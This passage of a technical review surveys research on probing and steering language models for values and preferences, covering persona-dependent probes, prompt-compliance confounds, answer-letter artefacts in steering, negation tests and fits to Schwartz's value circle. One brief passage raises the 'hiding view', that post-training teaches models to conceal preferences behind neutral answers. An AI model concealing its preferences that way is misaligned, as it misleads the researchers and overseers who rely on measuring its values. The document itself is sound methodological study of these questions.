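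Experiments on characters created by fine-tuning gave conflicting results. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's default assistant predicted the utilities of eleven fine-tuned versions of that model better than the assistant's own utilities did. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Either the two characters' preferences are represented in largely separate directions, or fine-tuning moved the information.

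An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, still on the ICML website, calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The conclusion of the later version claims only that "some preference information transfers across prompted personas". This weaker claim is a much better fit for the Qwen result and the probes' bias towards their original persona.

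### The prompt-compliance objection

The vector might measure how far the model is complying with its prompt rather than how much a character likes a task. Under Kross's prompt, a harmful task is the compliant choice, so a compliance direction would reverse too. It would also explain why steering made each character more pronounced.

Gilg and colleagues reply first that Kross chose the harmless task when they applied positive steering to that task's words. If the vector increased compliance with the persona, positive steering should have pushed him towards the harmful task whichever task's words it acted on. They also found that moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation barely weakened the effect. Choice probabilities ran from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before the move. This second result is weaker evidence, because the prompt was still in the model's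 context and the model could still comply with it.

They also point out that the probe was trained on an Assistant without a persona prompt, so its training did not reward detecting compliance with one. The characters fine-tuned into Llama had no persona prompt either. When a prompt included a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese, then offered a mathematics problem about cheese, it did not specify which preference should prevail. The probe still tracked the model's choices.

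These replies make it unlikely that simple compliance with a persona prompt explains the results. They are weaker against a broader version of the objection, which Gilg and colleagues acknowledge they have not ruled out. Every choice experiment included an instruction to pick a task, so adding the vector to one task's words might mark that task as the one to do without making the model represent it as better. The vector also separates true from false statements, where there is no task to pick, which is some evidence against this reading. But assistants learn to make true statements, so a vector for "what I should say" would separate them too.

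Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, encountered the same difficulty in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions to distinguish factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, and summarised its success as a margin:

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

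When a user declared opposite day and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers, the margin turned negative, and a direction for ethical answers reversed too. The researchers suspected that the directions tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt.

The new probe remained stable on basic science through long role-playing conversations, but the margin still reversed on questions about their topic. In one conversation about consciousness, the model came to represent the claim that it has subjective experience as the factual answer. Since that question has no agreed answer, the researchers also used a role play about chakras in which the model describes itself as a god, and found the same pattern. The model had not written either conversation. A science-fiction story presented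 as fiction had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the change as the model playing a role. Their study supports the persona view independently, since it used other concepts and no preference data. It also limits the view, because playing a role changed how the model represented matters relevant to that role but left its representation of general knowledge mostly intact. A bias probe's results could likewise be stable for some groups and questions and reverse for others.

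### Intrinsic and prompted values

When a model is told to prioritise a value, it might express that value through the same mechanism it uses unprompted, or through a different one. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared intrinsic values, which a model expresses with no system prompt, with prompted values, which a system prompt tells it to prioritise. They studied the ten values in Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B.

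The researchers took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations and collected answers under both conditions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value in question. The researchers then averaged the activations over the words of each answer. For each value, they computed an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector, one from each condition, by taking the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not.

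To find out what one vector has that the other lacks, they removed the first vector's component along the second. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and the prompted vector's dot product with itself is 10, so the component to remove is 0.8 times the prompted vector. This leaves (3, 1) − 0.8 × (3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8), which is 60 per cent as long as the intrinsic vector.

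In a separate analysis, Han and colleagues found a shared axis, the direction that captures as much as possible of both vectors, and a second axis perpendicular to it. In the example, the shared axis is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). The intrinsic vector lies on the positive side of the second axis and the prompted vector on the negative side. The researchers used these axes to classify individual neurons by which side they push towards.

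They then added each vector to the model's activations and gave it a questionnaire on values. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across five languages. The vectors came from English, so some of the effect must carry over to other languages.

| Vector added | Fixed answers, six-point scale | Free answers, rated 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
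| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both full vectors increased expression of the value. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector keeps much more of its effect than the other vector when the overlap is removed. The fixed answers support this conclusion, but the free answers do not, because removing the overlap cut both effects by about half. The researchers chose the layer and strength based on how well steering worked on this questionnaire, so these effects are probably somewhat overstated. Both full vectors still worked on separate tests, including one with dilemmas that set values against each other.

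Steering towards achievement with the intrinsic vector often produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals". With the overlap removed, 40 per cent of the two-word sequences under the intrinsic vector were distinct, compared with 20 per cent under the prompted one. A prompted value thus seems to consist partly of the prompt's vocabulary. The intrinsic vector may also partly represent the subject of the question rather than the value, since questions about careers tend to get answers that express achievement.

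What counts as "intrinsic" also depends on the experiment. Without a system prompt, the model still plays its default assistant role, and a value expressed in that role need not be present in every other role. Han and colleagues add to the persona view evidence that a prompt activates some of the same directions the model uses by default and also adds something that is not specific to any value. When they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476.

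They associate this common direction with following instructions. Steering along it improved compliance in translation tasks that specified a person's gender, which are unrelated to Schwartz's values, but did little for strict formatting tasks that the model could barely do without steering. Some of the change in activations under a persona prompt may therefore come from a general tendency to follow instructions. The Assistant's preference vector may still contain this component, even though it came from prompts without a persona. Measuring the overlap between the two directions in the same model would test the compliance objection more directly than moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn.

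## The view that current methods do not yet measure values

The hiding, change and persona views disagree about what happens to a model's values, but they all assume that researchers can measure those values. Sceptics doubt this. They argue that a probe's accuracy, a steering effect or a table of choices can result from how an experiment is designed, and that many studies have not ruled this out. They do not claim that models have no values or biases. Their case rests on separate studies that each found a particular fault, and the researchers who found the faults mostly propose repairs and go on using the methods.

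### Probes that learn the task themselves

Control tasks, as mentioned earlier, use random labels to check whether a probe has only memorised which words occur. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them, along with a way to put a number on the result. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

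selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer did about as well on the real tags (97.3) but much better on the random ones (92.8), so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

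Other researchers have questioned selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to accuracy on random tags, because activations that identify each word clearly make any list of tags easier to look up. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

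A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe could use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply to probes that count the letters in a word, because a token's identity does not reveal its spelling. That is right only if the test words are new to the probe, since it could memorise the counts for words in its training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For its controls, the study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in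 Qwen 2.5 7B. For a value probe, the likely shortcuts are subject matter and wording, and a control that assigns random labels to single words would not detect either.

### A corrected result on human preferences

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its own first version and shows how much faults in the data can inflate a result. Kirin tried to predict which of two replies in the same conversation a person had preferred, using the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset. In the first version, a small nonlinear network called the evaluator was right on 95.2 per cent of pairs and a linear probe on 84.5 per cent. The corrected figures are 64.7 and 61.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

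The evaluator had a position bias. It reads both replies and gives a score, s(first, second), which is positive when it picks the first. Kirin had trained it on replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. On a rerun it was right 94.9 per cent of the time in that order, but only 19.2 per cent of the time with the preferred reply second. In about three quarters of the pairs it picked whichever reply came first. The remedy is to score each pair both ways round. With c for the chosen reply and r for the rejected one,

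content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

Suppose s(c, r) is 1.0 and s(r, c) is 1.6. The original test counts this pair as correct because 1.0 is positive. But the content part is −0.3, so the evaluator slightly favours the rejected reply, and the score is positive only because the order part is 1.3. Counting a pair as correct only when its content part is positive gives the figure of 64.7 per cent.

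The linear probe's problem was leakage between the training and test data. Kirin had made two examples from each pair, the difference between the two activations, Δ, and its negative, −Δ, and then divided the examples between training and testing without keeping the two examples from each pair together. A linear probe with no offset gives Δ and −Δ exactly opposite scores, so if it had fitted one in training, it automatically got the other right in the test. Keeping both examples on the same side of the split removed this advantage.

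Leakage can also push accuracy down. A probe that scored one reply at a time had labelled only 21.75 per cent of replies correctly, because most test replies had a partner in the training data with the same conversation and the opposite label. The first version took this as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison and not as a property of each reply. A linear probe cannot show that, since

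w · (h_c − h_r) = w · h_c − w · h_r,

which is a score for each reply followed by a subtraction. After the correction, the two kinds of probe ranked the same pairs with 61.5 and 60.8 per cent accuracy, a difference that could be chance.

The second version overcorrected by cutting off the ends of long conversations, where the replies are. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and they counted as errors. That lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent when Kirin kept the end of the conversation and used the same activations from all four loops.

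The checks Kirin ran at the time did not catch these errors. For the evaluator, Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs, and the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This check could not detect a constant bonus for whichever reply came first, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. The first version also reported that test accuracy peaked at 95.2 per cent and then fell to 62.4 with further training, and it attributed the peak to a learning-rate schedule that had stopped at the right moment. When each pair was scored in both orders, accuracy rose gradually from 63.7 to 65.3 per cent, with no peak.

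A weak signal remains, since the linear probe beats a rule based on the length of the replies and the size of their activations by 8.6 points. People also disagree about which reply is better, so no probe could reach 100 per cent on these labels. The study covers one model family and one dataset, and its correction does not automatically apply to other work. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested their probe on lists that shared no items with the training list, which rules out this kind of leakage.

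### Steering that follows the answer letter

Unlike probing, steering shows that a direction affects the output, but it can still be unclear which part of the output the direction controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

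The researchers used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made difference-in-means vectors for three changes of judgement: from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected, and from normal to expected. To build them, they recorded the activation just before the model would answer, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each vector, its layer and its strength fixed, and changed only which label each letter stood for.

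The change from taboo to expected, for example, was also a change from A to C when the researchers built the vector. Suppose that in the test A stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector for the judgement should now raise A relative to B, whereas a vector for the letter should still raise C relative to A. Gao and colleagues measured both:

label effect = change in [log P(letter for expected) − log P(letter for taboo)]

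letter effect = change in [log P(C) − log P(A)]

The table shows effects averaged over the models and the three changes of judgement, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. An effect of 3.0 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Label effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0.00 |
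| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |

The vectors look very effective in the first row, and only the other rows show that they mostly follow letters. If steering moved only the letters, and left the third letter midway between the other two, the label effect would average about −1.5 in the two rows where every label changes its letter, and 0 in the last three. The measured values are all higher, though barely so in the last row, so the vectors also seem to carry some of the judgement. Much of that may come from Qwen, the only one of the four models whose responses followed the labels more than the letters in a larger version of the test.

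That version also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect depended more on the letter, or its counterpart in the new set, than on the row. It was much weaker with unfamiliar letters, falling from 3.36 to 0.28 in Gemma when X, Y and Z replaced A, B and C, so much of it was specific to the original letters.

The researchers then looked for the part of each vector that was responsible. For a set of training prompts, they computed the direction in which a small push most quickly changes the difference between two letters' logits. A few directions summarised most of these results, and the researchers split each steering vector into a component along them and a remainder:

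v = v_letters + v_rest, with ‖v‖² = ‖v_letters‖² + ‖v_rest‖²

The letter component made up 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared norm but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0 per cent. Removing the letter component did not make the vector follow the labels any better, so the remainder was not a clean judgement vector. When the researchers instead built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished.

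The fault does not appear on every dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the label effect exceeded the letter effect under all five reassignments. But the researchers steered three of the four models near the middle layer on that dataset, and three quarters of the way through on NormBank. In the middle layers, the label effect slightly exceeded the letter effect on NormBank too, so the choice of layer may explain the reversal just as well as the dataset does.

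Multiple-choice tests can also miss an effect. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama 2 by comparing the models' choices between two options with their written answers, which judges rated from 0 to 10. A refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing option but hardly changed the written answers (−0.13 points, interval −0.54 to 0.18). A sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score of the sycophantic option but made written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic.

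### Probes that fail under negation

A probe for what a model accepts as true should give opposite readings for a claim and its negation. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a similar requirement to train a probe without labels. Each statement appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

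loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would otherwise be a perfect solution. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. However, the formula does not refer to truth, so any feature that flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions can produce a low loss. The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "true".

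Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether such probes treat harmful and safe statements as opposites. They used 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. One dataset consisted of 625 pairs that differed by the word "not", and another of 622 pairs that also included rewordings, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each pair gives four probabilities, two for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No" (S_Y and S_N), and two for the harmful one (H_Y and H_N). The researchers defined two metrics:

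polar consistency = ½[(S_Y − H_N)² + (S_N − H_Y)²] × sign(S_Y − H_Y) × sign(H_N − S_N)

contradiction index = S_Y × H_Y + S_N × H_N

A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so the squared differences should be close to zero. Polar consistency is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions disagree about which statement the probe favours. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Lower values of the index are supposed to be better, as are small positive values of polar consistency. The researchers illustrate the metrics with invented probabilities.

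| Case | S_Y | S_N | H_Y | H_N | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The metrics test only coherence. They barely distinguish a probe that accepts every safe statement from one that accepts every harmful statement, and the case with no clear preference has the lowest contradiction index in the table. A probe that always gave 0.5 would score 0 on polar consistency and 0.5 on the contradiction index.

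In models with at least 2 billion parameters, probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy in 28 per cent of layers, compared with only 1.6 per cent in smaller models. Probes were more accurate and less contradictory in instruction-tuned models than in untuned ones. But even in the larger models' layers where accuracy reached 75 per cent, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 expected of a probe that has learned nothing.

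The researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to test whether the probes were responding to negation. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe could not have succeeded just by detecting it. This is fair evidence that the better probes respond to what "not" does to a sentence. It is less clear that they measure belief, since they might instead track which answer is appropriate, as with Gemma's preference vector.

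### Preferences that depend on the form of the question

Researchers often train probes to predict a model's choices or survey answers, so a fault in the questions carries over to the probe. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of scoring answers to 206 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people how important family is to them, for example. Each method gives a probability for every option i:

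token likelihood: p(i) = e^(l_i) / Σ e^(l_j)

sequence perplexity: p(i) = (1/PPL_i) / Σ (1/PPL_j)

text generation: p(i) = n_i / N

Here l_i is the logit of the option's letter. PPL_i is the perplexity of the full answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. If two answers have perplexities of 2 and 4, the method gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In the last formula, n_i is the number of times the model picks the option in N = 10 sampled answers.

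Shen and colleagues changed the style of the prompt, reversed the letters attached to the options, and replaced the letters with other symbols. These changes don't alter the meaning of the question, but all three methods often gave a different answer after them. They found that sequence perplexity was the most robust method overall and that larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. Counting only the token for "A" without a space before it could also change the chosen answer on more than half of the questions, because some models put most of their probability on the token with the space.

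Another test was whether the survey scores predict how a model judges actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers to a survey question. In one, a spouse suggests moving elderly parents into the family home, and the main character either agrees or proposes assisted living nearby. Each model rated how much it favoured each action. In most cases these ratings had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 with the survey scores, so the scores account for at most 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. For two Qwen models the correlation reached about 0.4 with text generation.

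A weak correlation could mean that the model has no stable value behind its answers, but unreliable measurement would produce one as well. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the observed correlation is roughly

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂).

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as 0.25. The instability that Shen and colleagues found therefore limits what their second result can show. The action ratings are also only another kind of answer, since the models did not carry out any of the actions.

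Studies of stated and revealed preferences face a similar difficulty. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about a general principle and then gave them specific choices. One general question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The matching choices asked for "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse and another about an engineer. The deviation is the change in how often the model follows the principle:

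D = |P(principle, given the specific situation) − P(principle, asked in general)|

It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not every deviation is an inconsistency, though. Another general question was about the model's belief that people do or do not put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, while the specific prompts told the model to play a character and pick someone. A model can choose one thing while believing that most people prefer another, without being inconsistent. The pronoun test also offered no neutral option such as "they", so a model could not fully act on the principle it had endorsed.

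In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models, with and without the option of a neutral answer. The stated ranking came from questions about which of two values matters more, and the revealed ranking came from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Each test had one version in which the model had to choose and another in which it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

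When models had to choose in both tests, the match between the rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only for the stated preferences improved the match in most models. In Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could answer neutrally in both tests, the correlation fell to near zero or below in many of them, because they seldom made a definite choice in the dilemmas, which left little to rank. A correlation over 16 values is imprecise for any one model, but the pattern across models suggests that a reported gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

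Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make weak or undecided preferences look definite. Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of answers about stated preferences were neutral. Defenders of the hiding view could reply that post-training teaches models to say "Depends", so a neutral answer conceals a preference just as a refusal does. The rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 is hard to explain if models have no preferences, because they should not then choose consistently across two very different tests. It is also hard to explain if models conceal all their preferences, because they should not then reveal the stronger ones when offered a neutral option. However, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether a particular "Depends" reflects indifference or training.

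### Controls for each fault

Researchers test whether a probe's success depends on the model by comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a request would call for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.09 per cent of the time. Two text classifiers, one based on short word sequences and the other on sentence embeddings, were each right about 62 per cent of the time. Gilg and colleagues used a text encoder for the same purpose. A tie with a strong encoder would be harder to interpret, since an encoder can represent meaning as well as wording.

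Held-out topics guard against leakage and against probes that detect a subject instead of a value. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed models for the authorship of a text, kept all texts from the same source group on one side of the split. It also shuffled the labels within groups and compared the probes with baselines that used word and character sequences, 14 surface statistics such as text length, and the model's unprocessed input embeddings. Some of the best evidence for value probes still lacks such a comparison. *BACH-V* (2026) found that probes for particular values responded more to texts about the matching value than to texts about other values, in abstract definitions, descriptions of events and decisions. This makes it unlikely that the probes detect only general features of value-related text. But texts about the same value, such as security, also share vocabulary.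 A word-based classifier trained on the definitions and tested on the decisions would show how much of the result this shared vocabulary explains.

Comparison with random directions of the same length can show whether a steering effect depends on the particular vector or whether any change of that size would produce it, but not what the vector represents. The letter effect on NormBank remained large after Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random directions, because a vector for the letter C is just as specific as a vector for "expected".

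Researchers need to vary the answer format to separate those two possibilities. For multiple-choice questions, they can reassign the letters, present each pair in both orders, allow neutral answers and compare the choices with free-text responses. Yes-or-no decisions need the same kind of test. Fuentes and Mueller chose their hiring vector partly because it favoured "Yes" over "No", so it may contain a direction for the word "Yes". Researchers could check this by asking the model whether to reject each candidate, since a vector for suitability should then make "No" more likely.

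## Whether the directions found correspond to human values

A direction can pass every control for memorised words, leaked data and answer letters and still be mislabelled. A direction labelled "benevolence" may represent that value, so that moving activations along it changes how much weight the model gives to other people's welfare. It may only track whether a text is about helping people, regardless of whether the text praises help or mocks it. Or it may raise the probability of words such as "kind" and "volunteer" and do little else.

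These interpretations predict different results. A topic direction separates texts about helping from texts about the weather, but barely separates a person who helps a stranger from one who refuses. A direction for a set of words should not detect benevolence in a story that shows it without using those words. A value direction should separate the helper from the refuser, affect decisions that were not used to find it, and change the outcome in predictable cases where values conflict. Psychology also predicts how the directions for different values should relate to one another.

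### Schwartz's circle and the cosine test

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values includes ten values, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) lists as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Benevolence, for example, is next to universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Values conflict when acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two main oppositions as openness to change against conservation, and self-transcendence against self-enhancement. Self-direction is therefore opposite security and conformity, and benevolence is opposite power and achievement.

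If a model's value vectors represent these values, the cosines between them should follow the circle. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a finer version of the theory that has 20 values and splits benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability. Twenty evenly spaced values are 18 degrees apart, so two values k steps apart should have

expected similarity = cos(k × 18°).

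This gives 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's vectors are (10, 2) for caring, (10, 1) for concern for equality and (10, −3) for dominance. Their cosines are all high because they share a large first number. Before comparing the vectors, the researchers subtract the average of all of them, here (10, 0), which leaves (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3).

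| Pair | Steps apart | Expected from the circle | Invented vectors | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and equality | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equality and dominance | 9 | −0.95 | 0.92 | −1.00 |
| Caring and dominance | 10 | −1.00 | 0.88 | −1.00 |

Subtracting the shared component reveals a structure that it hid, but a negative cosine after the subtraction means only that two vectors differ from the average in opposite ways. Caring and dominance have a negative cosine in the last column, yet their original vectors point in almost the same direction, and adding either one to an activation would have a similar effect.

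A good fit to the circle would not rule out the topic reading either. Texts about caring and texts about equality mention many of the same things, while texts about dominance mention others, so topic directions could also form a rough circle.

### Opposed values with similar vectors

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConVA, a method that tries to keep topics out of its value vectors from the start. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", the texts with it were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial". The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A probe trained on these texts could have learned to recognise the topic of digital security instead of the value.

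They then had GPT-4o write a positive text and rewrite it so that the character acted on the opposite value, keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as close to the original as possible. The two sets now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and most of the rest, such as "safe" and "freely", reflected the contrast between the value and its opposite. For each value, Jin and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. They used the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the value vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Because both sets deal with the same situations, a probe that only detected the subject could not tell them apart.

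Jin and colleagues examined what the vectors contained by computing which tokens each one made most likely at layer 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The benevolence vector gave "volunteer", the hedonism vector "indulge" and the achievement vector "perseverance". They take this as evidence that the vectors have the intended meanings, but vectors that represented only words associated with each value would give the same result. The security vector's top token was "Installing", and several lists included fragments of computer code. Jin and colleagues also leave out the last five layers, including layer 31, when steering, so the vectors they examined are not the ones that change the model's answers.

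At layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same part of Schwartz's circle had similar vectors, as measured by cosine, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models do not replicate the human value system. The invented example suggests another explanation. Jin and colleagues describe taking cosines without subtracting an average, so a component shared by all the vectors would make even opposed values look alike.

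Vectors for different values can share a very large component. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation, in three chat models. It first built a vector for each value by contrasting responses that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with responses that violated them all. These vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another. Some overlap was inevitable because the same pair of responses could contribute to several vectors. But vectors built from scenarios about a single value also lined up with a general direction from violation to compliance. A vector labelled "integrity" may therefore represent little more than good conduct in general.

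To isolate a value, Mittal and colleagues had the model answer the same scenario under two prompts, one listing all the relevant values and the other leaving out the target value. They kept a pair of responses only if another language model judged that the first complied with the target value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

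Some of this drop may be noise. The filter left 384 pairs for Qwen, or about 18 per value. An average over so few pairs contains much random variation, and random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Building two vectors for the same value from separate halves of the data would help test this. If those two were also nearly perpendicular, the low cosines between different values would be weak evidence that the model represents those values differently.

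### The fit between steering vectors and the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the circle. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. Most of the value-laden answers come from arguments that people wrote, while a language model wrote most of the neutral ones.

They compared seven ways of finding a steering vector. Four derive it from differences between activations. CAA takes a difference in means, SAS works with the features of a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates the activation instead of adding to it, and ODESteer moves it in a series of small steps. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, derive the vector from a training objective for the model's answers. OPT, for example, uses gradient descent to minimise

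loss = −Σ log P(value answer) − Σ log(1 − P(neutral answer)).

Any vector that changes the answers can do well on this loss, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The fit is the rank correlation, across all 190 pairs of values, between the cosine of the two values' directions and the similarity expected from the circle. The last column shows the increase in the share of questions on which the base model chose the value-laden answer when it was steered.

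| Source of the vectors | Fit, base model | Fit, instruction-tuned model | Gain from steering the base model, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |

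OPT and SphericalSteer change the answers about equally often, but only SphericalSteer's vectors fit the circle at all. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents a value. The paper's claim that the two families steer comparably well is less well supported on Llama-3.1-8B, where the three training-based methods gained 6 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained 17.6 to 19.9.

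A correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the cosines. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that questionnaires given to people recover the circle only approximately, so a perfect fit would be surprising. They also report a probability below 10⁻¹³ that the best result is due to chance, but this calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they all come from 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values and recomputing the correlation would be a fairer test. In 11 of the pairs, both members are subdivisions of a single value, such as personal and societal security. These lie close together on the circle and would share vocabulary whether or not the vectors represent values.

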